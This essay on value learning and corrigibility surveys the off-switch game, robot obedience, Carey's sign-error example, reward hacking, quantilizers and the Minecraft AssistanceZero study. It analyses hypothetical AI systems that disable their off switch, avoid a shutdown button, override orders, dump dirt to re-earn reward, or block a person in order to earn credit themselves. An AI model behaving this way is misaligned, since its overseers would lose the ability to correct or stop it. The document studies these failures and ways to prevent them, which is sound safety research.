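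*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can learn from one action, even by a person who never errs, if it ignores the possibility that the person is teaching it. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the commuter wants only the toll road and that she likes both roads equally. She would always take the toll road under the first goal and half the time under the second, so seeing her take it raises the robot's belief in the first only to two thirds. If two goals have exactly the same best actions, seeing one of them doesn't change the robot's belief at all. The paper proposes that the robot instead interpret the action as an attempt to teach it, which under certain conditions recovers an optimal solution to the full assistance game.

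### The off-switch game

People should be able to stop a robot that has misunderstood them. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that doesn't know the goal it serves would leave its off switch working. The robot can take an action at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

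Let the action be worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and let being switched off be worth 0. Acting at once yields

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2.$$

If the robot waits, and she always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot benefits from waiting because it learns from her decision whether the action is good, even though it already thinks that the action is probably good.

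Now suppose she decides wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$. She allows a good action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a bad one with probability $\varepsilon$, so waiting yields

$$0.6(1-\varepsilon) \times 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon \times 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon.$$

| Her error rate, ε | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Waits |
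| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Waits |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2 | Waits |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Acts at once |

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot's own best guess is wrong. The two are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, so the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. A robot that was 95 per cent sure would defer only to someone who erred less than 5 per cent of the time.

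Unequal stakes change how reliable a person must be for the robot to defer to them. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01. Acting at once yields 4.9 on average, while waiting for a person who errs with probability $\varepsilon$ yields $9.9 - 14.9\varepsilon$. Even though the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it should defer to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. It will do so only if its estimate includes the 1 per cent chance of disaster.

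Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value defers only if the person never errs.

For people who err more often when less is at stake, they assume that the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

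$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply this rises as the action gets better for her, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track her interests. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if it were switched off for no reason. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler pressing the switch is almost no evidence that the car is driving badly.

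Later work relaxed the assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered several models of limited rationality and again found that an AI refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

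A robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences can't tell which actions are worth proposing, so a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait for the person's decision but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about her goals elsewhere, it might disable the off switch, learn what she wants from that other source and then decide for itself.

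The calculation also requires the robot to know $\varepsilon$, which brings back the problem of telling goals from mistakes. When the robot proposes the free road and the commuter stops it, her objection may reflect what she wants, or she may mistakenly believe that the toll road saves 40 minutes. The robot has to estimate how often she is wrong before it can decide how much weight to give her objection.

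### Disobedience with a good model and a bad one

A person can also give orders other than to stop. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and may carry it out or do something else. The robot infers the person's goals from her orders, which follow the Boltzmann rule, and picks the action that is best under its current estimate of those goals.

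A robot that maximises average reward under a correct model provably never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys a person's orders, and the two behave identically only if the person never errs. The robot can't improve on her decisions without sometimes disobeying. As it learns her goals, it starts to follow only the orders that are good for her. The more often she errs, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, but the longer the robot takes to learn enough to be useful.

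How obedient the robot is at first depends on how it summarises its belief about the person's goals. If it uses the single goal that makes her orders most probable, it will follow her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of her goals would. If it averages over goals, its prior may lead it to refuse that order. Averaging is better in theory, but the single estimate is less sensitive to one kind of error, since the robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how noisy she is.

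These guarantees fail if the robot's list of features leaves out something the commuter cares about. Suppose she can choose between three routes that take 20, 30 and 40 minutes and cost two, three and four dollars. She orders the middle one because it passes her daughter's school. A robot that considers only time and cost can't account for this choice, because no pair of weights makes the middle route better than both of the others. If she likes saving time and money, the first route is best, and if she likes spending them, the last one is. The robot will therefore override her every morning, no matter how many times she orders the middle route.

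Milli and colleagues found that when a robot's model of a person's goals is missing relevant features, the robot obeys less than it should and may serve the person worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, but it still does better than a robot that always obeys. They recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest that a robot using the single best-fitting goal should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should start obeying. They want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

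### When the robot doesn't know that it is wrong

Ryan Carey objects that the theorems exclude the case in which people most need an off switch, when the robot's software is faulty. His example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) is a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

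The faulty robot thinks that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes it whatever the person says. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other cases, her expected value is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better than both the safe one and shutting down, whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Nothing it concludes about $\theta$ from her orders can therefore change its choice. Its belief about $\theta$ won't converge on the true value either, because it interprets her orders using the wrong reward function.

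Carey compares several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code the robot to shut down when she tells it to. She can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Her expected value rises to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, the faulty version will do so.
- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and she gains nothing.
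- They can pay it exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. It then has no reason to resist, but the slightest benefit from avoiding the button tips the balance, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

A defender could reply that the robot should have allowed for a sign error. If it had given such an error some probability, it could have taken a shutdown order as evidence that its reward function was faulty. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with that many possibilities. Engineers would have to use approximations, which would contain errors too. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can check, not on the robot's entire reward function and prior being right.

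The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named wrong models as a subject for future work. Their theorem explains why a robot with a good model would accept correction, and Carey's example shows that this willingness can't be the only safeguard. Carey chose the numbers to make the loss large, so the example doesn't show how often a realistic error would have such an effect.

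### Pushing a slightly wrong reward too far

A robot may also do harm by pursuing a nearly correct goal too effectively. The coffee paper mentions a vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that this is a general danger of incomplete goals. When a goal leaves out some of what a person values, and everything she values draws on the same limited resources, a powerful optimiser takes resources from what the goal omits to get more of what it includes. Under fairly general conditions, maximising any fixed, incomplete goal leads to arbitrarily large losses. For example, a navigation system that counts only minutes and dollars may at first save the commuter ten minutes without making the trip worse in any other way. To save the next minute, it might route her along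 narrow back lanes, and to save another, it might make the car brake late at every junction.

The thesis gives two theoretical remedies: people can keep updating the goal as the robot acts, or the robot can limit how much it changes the world. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists another, the *quantilizer*, which ranks a distribution of ordinary actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent instead of always taking the best. Suppose that one in a thousand of the routes people normally drive is disastrous but is ranked highest by the system. A maximiser would choose such a route every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent would choose one 1 per cent of the time. However, the quantilizer also misses the best route most of the time.

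Uncertainty about the goal doesn't remove this problem. According to the same essay, a system that had learned everything it could about the person's utility function would average the functions that remained and maximise the result, so it would be back to optimising a single function. Once the system expects to learn nothing more from the commuter, it has no reason to wait for her decision, even if many explanations of her behaviour still fit the evidence.

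### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

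A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

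Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The search then uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house.

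The assistant also needs a model of the person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two assumed that people pursue their goal almost perfectly, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real people's actions badly. They finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. Models that only copied people's actions predicted them much better but built too slowly. The most accurate of these finished 17 per cent in five minutes. The most useful models combined copying with planning. One of them finished 44 per cent and predicted actions nearly as well as the best copying model. Assistants trained with the first two models were the least helpful when paired with the other models.

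This is a practical case of misspecification, and the repair came from data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and used these to learn how people tend to go about it. They then compared assistants using the combined model as the simulated person:

| Assistant | Share of the house that the assistant built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
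| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict a person's next action | 2.3 per cent | 240 |
| The same, then trained to copy an expert assistant | 2.9 per cent | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0 per cent | 179 |

Finally, 16 people each built a house alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. On a helpfulness scale of 1 to 5, they gave the copying assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. How it learned from corrections impressed them. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

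The study is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. It is weaker evidence about telling goals from mistakes, because the experimenters gave every participant a plan to follow, so any block that departed from it was a mistake by definition. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less to gain from merely looking successful. But here too the goal would come from a written description, whereas a real user may not know what she wants.

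### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much these problems matter depends on how much of a person's goals the AI needs to know. Christiano distinguishes two aims. In *narrow value learning*, the AI tries to learn what someone is doing now and the practical concerns that guide her, such as getting to work by nine without overspending. In *ambitious value learning*, it tries to learn what she wants in the long run, well enough that it could keep pursuing it after her death. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* defines the ambitious aim as inferring a utility function that is safe to maximise. A narrow system might tell the commuter that she has misjudged the journey time, while an ambitious one might conclude that she would be happier in another city and start arranging the move.

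The ambitious aim requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubts that "what I want" has a single meaning in many of these cases. The narrow aim looks much easier, since a system only has to do as well as the person and make the kinds of improvement she would reliably recognise. But it may not be enough, because machines will eventually make much better long-term plans than people do, and a system that has learned only a person's immediate goals can't judge such plans.

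Christiano thinks the narrow approach goes further than this suggests, for three reasons. First, some of the goals people pursue as steps towards others are clear and very general, such as keeping control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these and leave people in control of the results. Second, an AI might help people think even if it can't predict what they will conclude. It would need to recognise errors that work against what they are trying to do at that moment, which doesn't require a theory of their deepest values. Third, people with good assistants can form and carry out plans they couldn't manage alone, so help with short-term goals may also help them achieve long-term ones.

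Christiano's argument shifts much of the difficulty to robustly learning ideas such as "remaining in control", and an AI that misunderstood them could do serious damage. He answers that the AI can keep asking its users as conditions change. He expects narrow value learning to make controlling even very capable systems much easier, but says that nobody yet understands the connection well.

Quanta Magazine sets out the three principles from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell argues that nobody can write down every goal, exception and caveat in advance, so a machine that treats its instructions as complete will pursue the wrong thing and resist being switched off. In his example, a robot called Robbie is deciding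 whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, letting her decide is worth 18 on average, because she turns down the bookings that would be bad for her.

Russell acknowledges two main difficulties. Human behaviour is so far from rational that it may be very hard to reconstruct the preferences behind it. Preferences also change, sometimes within minutes, and a machine that serves them could learn to make them easier to satisfy. He suggests that machines also learn which changes in their preferences people consider acceptable. Christiano told the magazine that Russell and his colleagues had greatly clarified what AI developers should aim for, which is a more limited claim than saying they had shown how to achieve it.

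Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 study on learning people's biases, belonged to Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has said that the group is not even investigating a plan to run IRL on human behaviour until machines discover everyone's true utility function. Some readers understand Russell to propose this, and Shah said he wrote a series of essays partly to correct that impression. When a critic replied that Russell's own articles seemed to describe such a plan, Shah agreed that they sounded that way but doubted that Russell intended it. He thought the important difference was between acting while uncertain about a utility function and acting on one that is treated as known.

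That difference matters most while the system still has something to learn from people. If the commuter believes the toll road saves 40 minutes, a system that is unsure of her goals can show her the real journey times and let her choose again, without first having to decide whether her earlier trips were mistakes.
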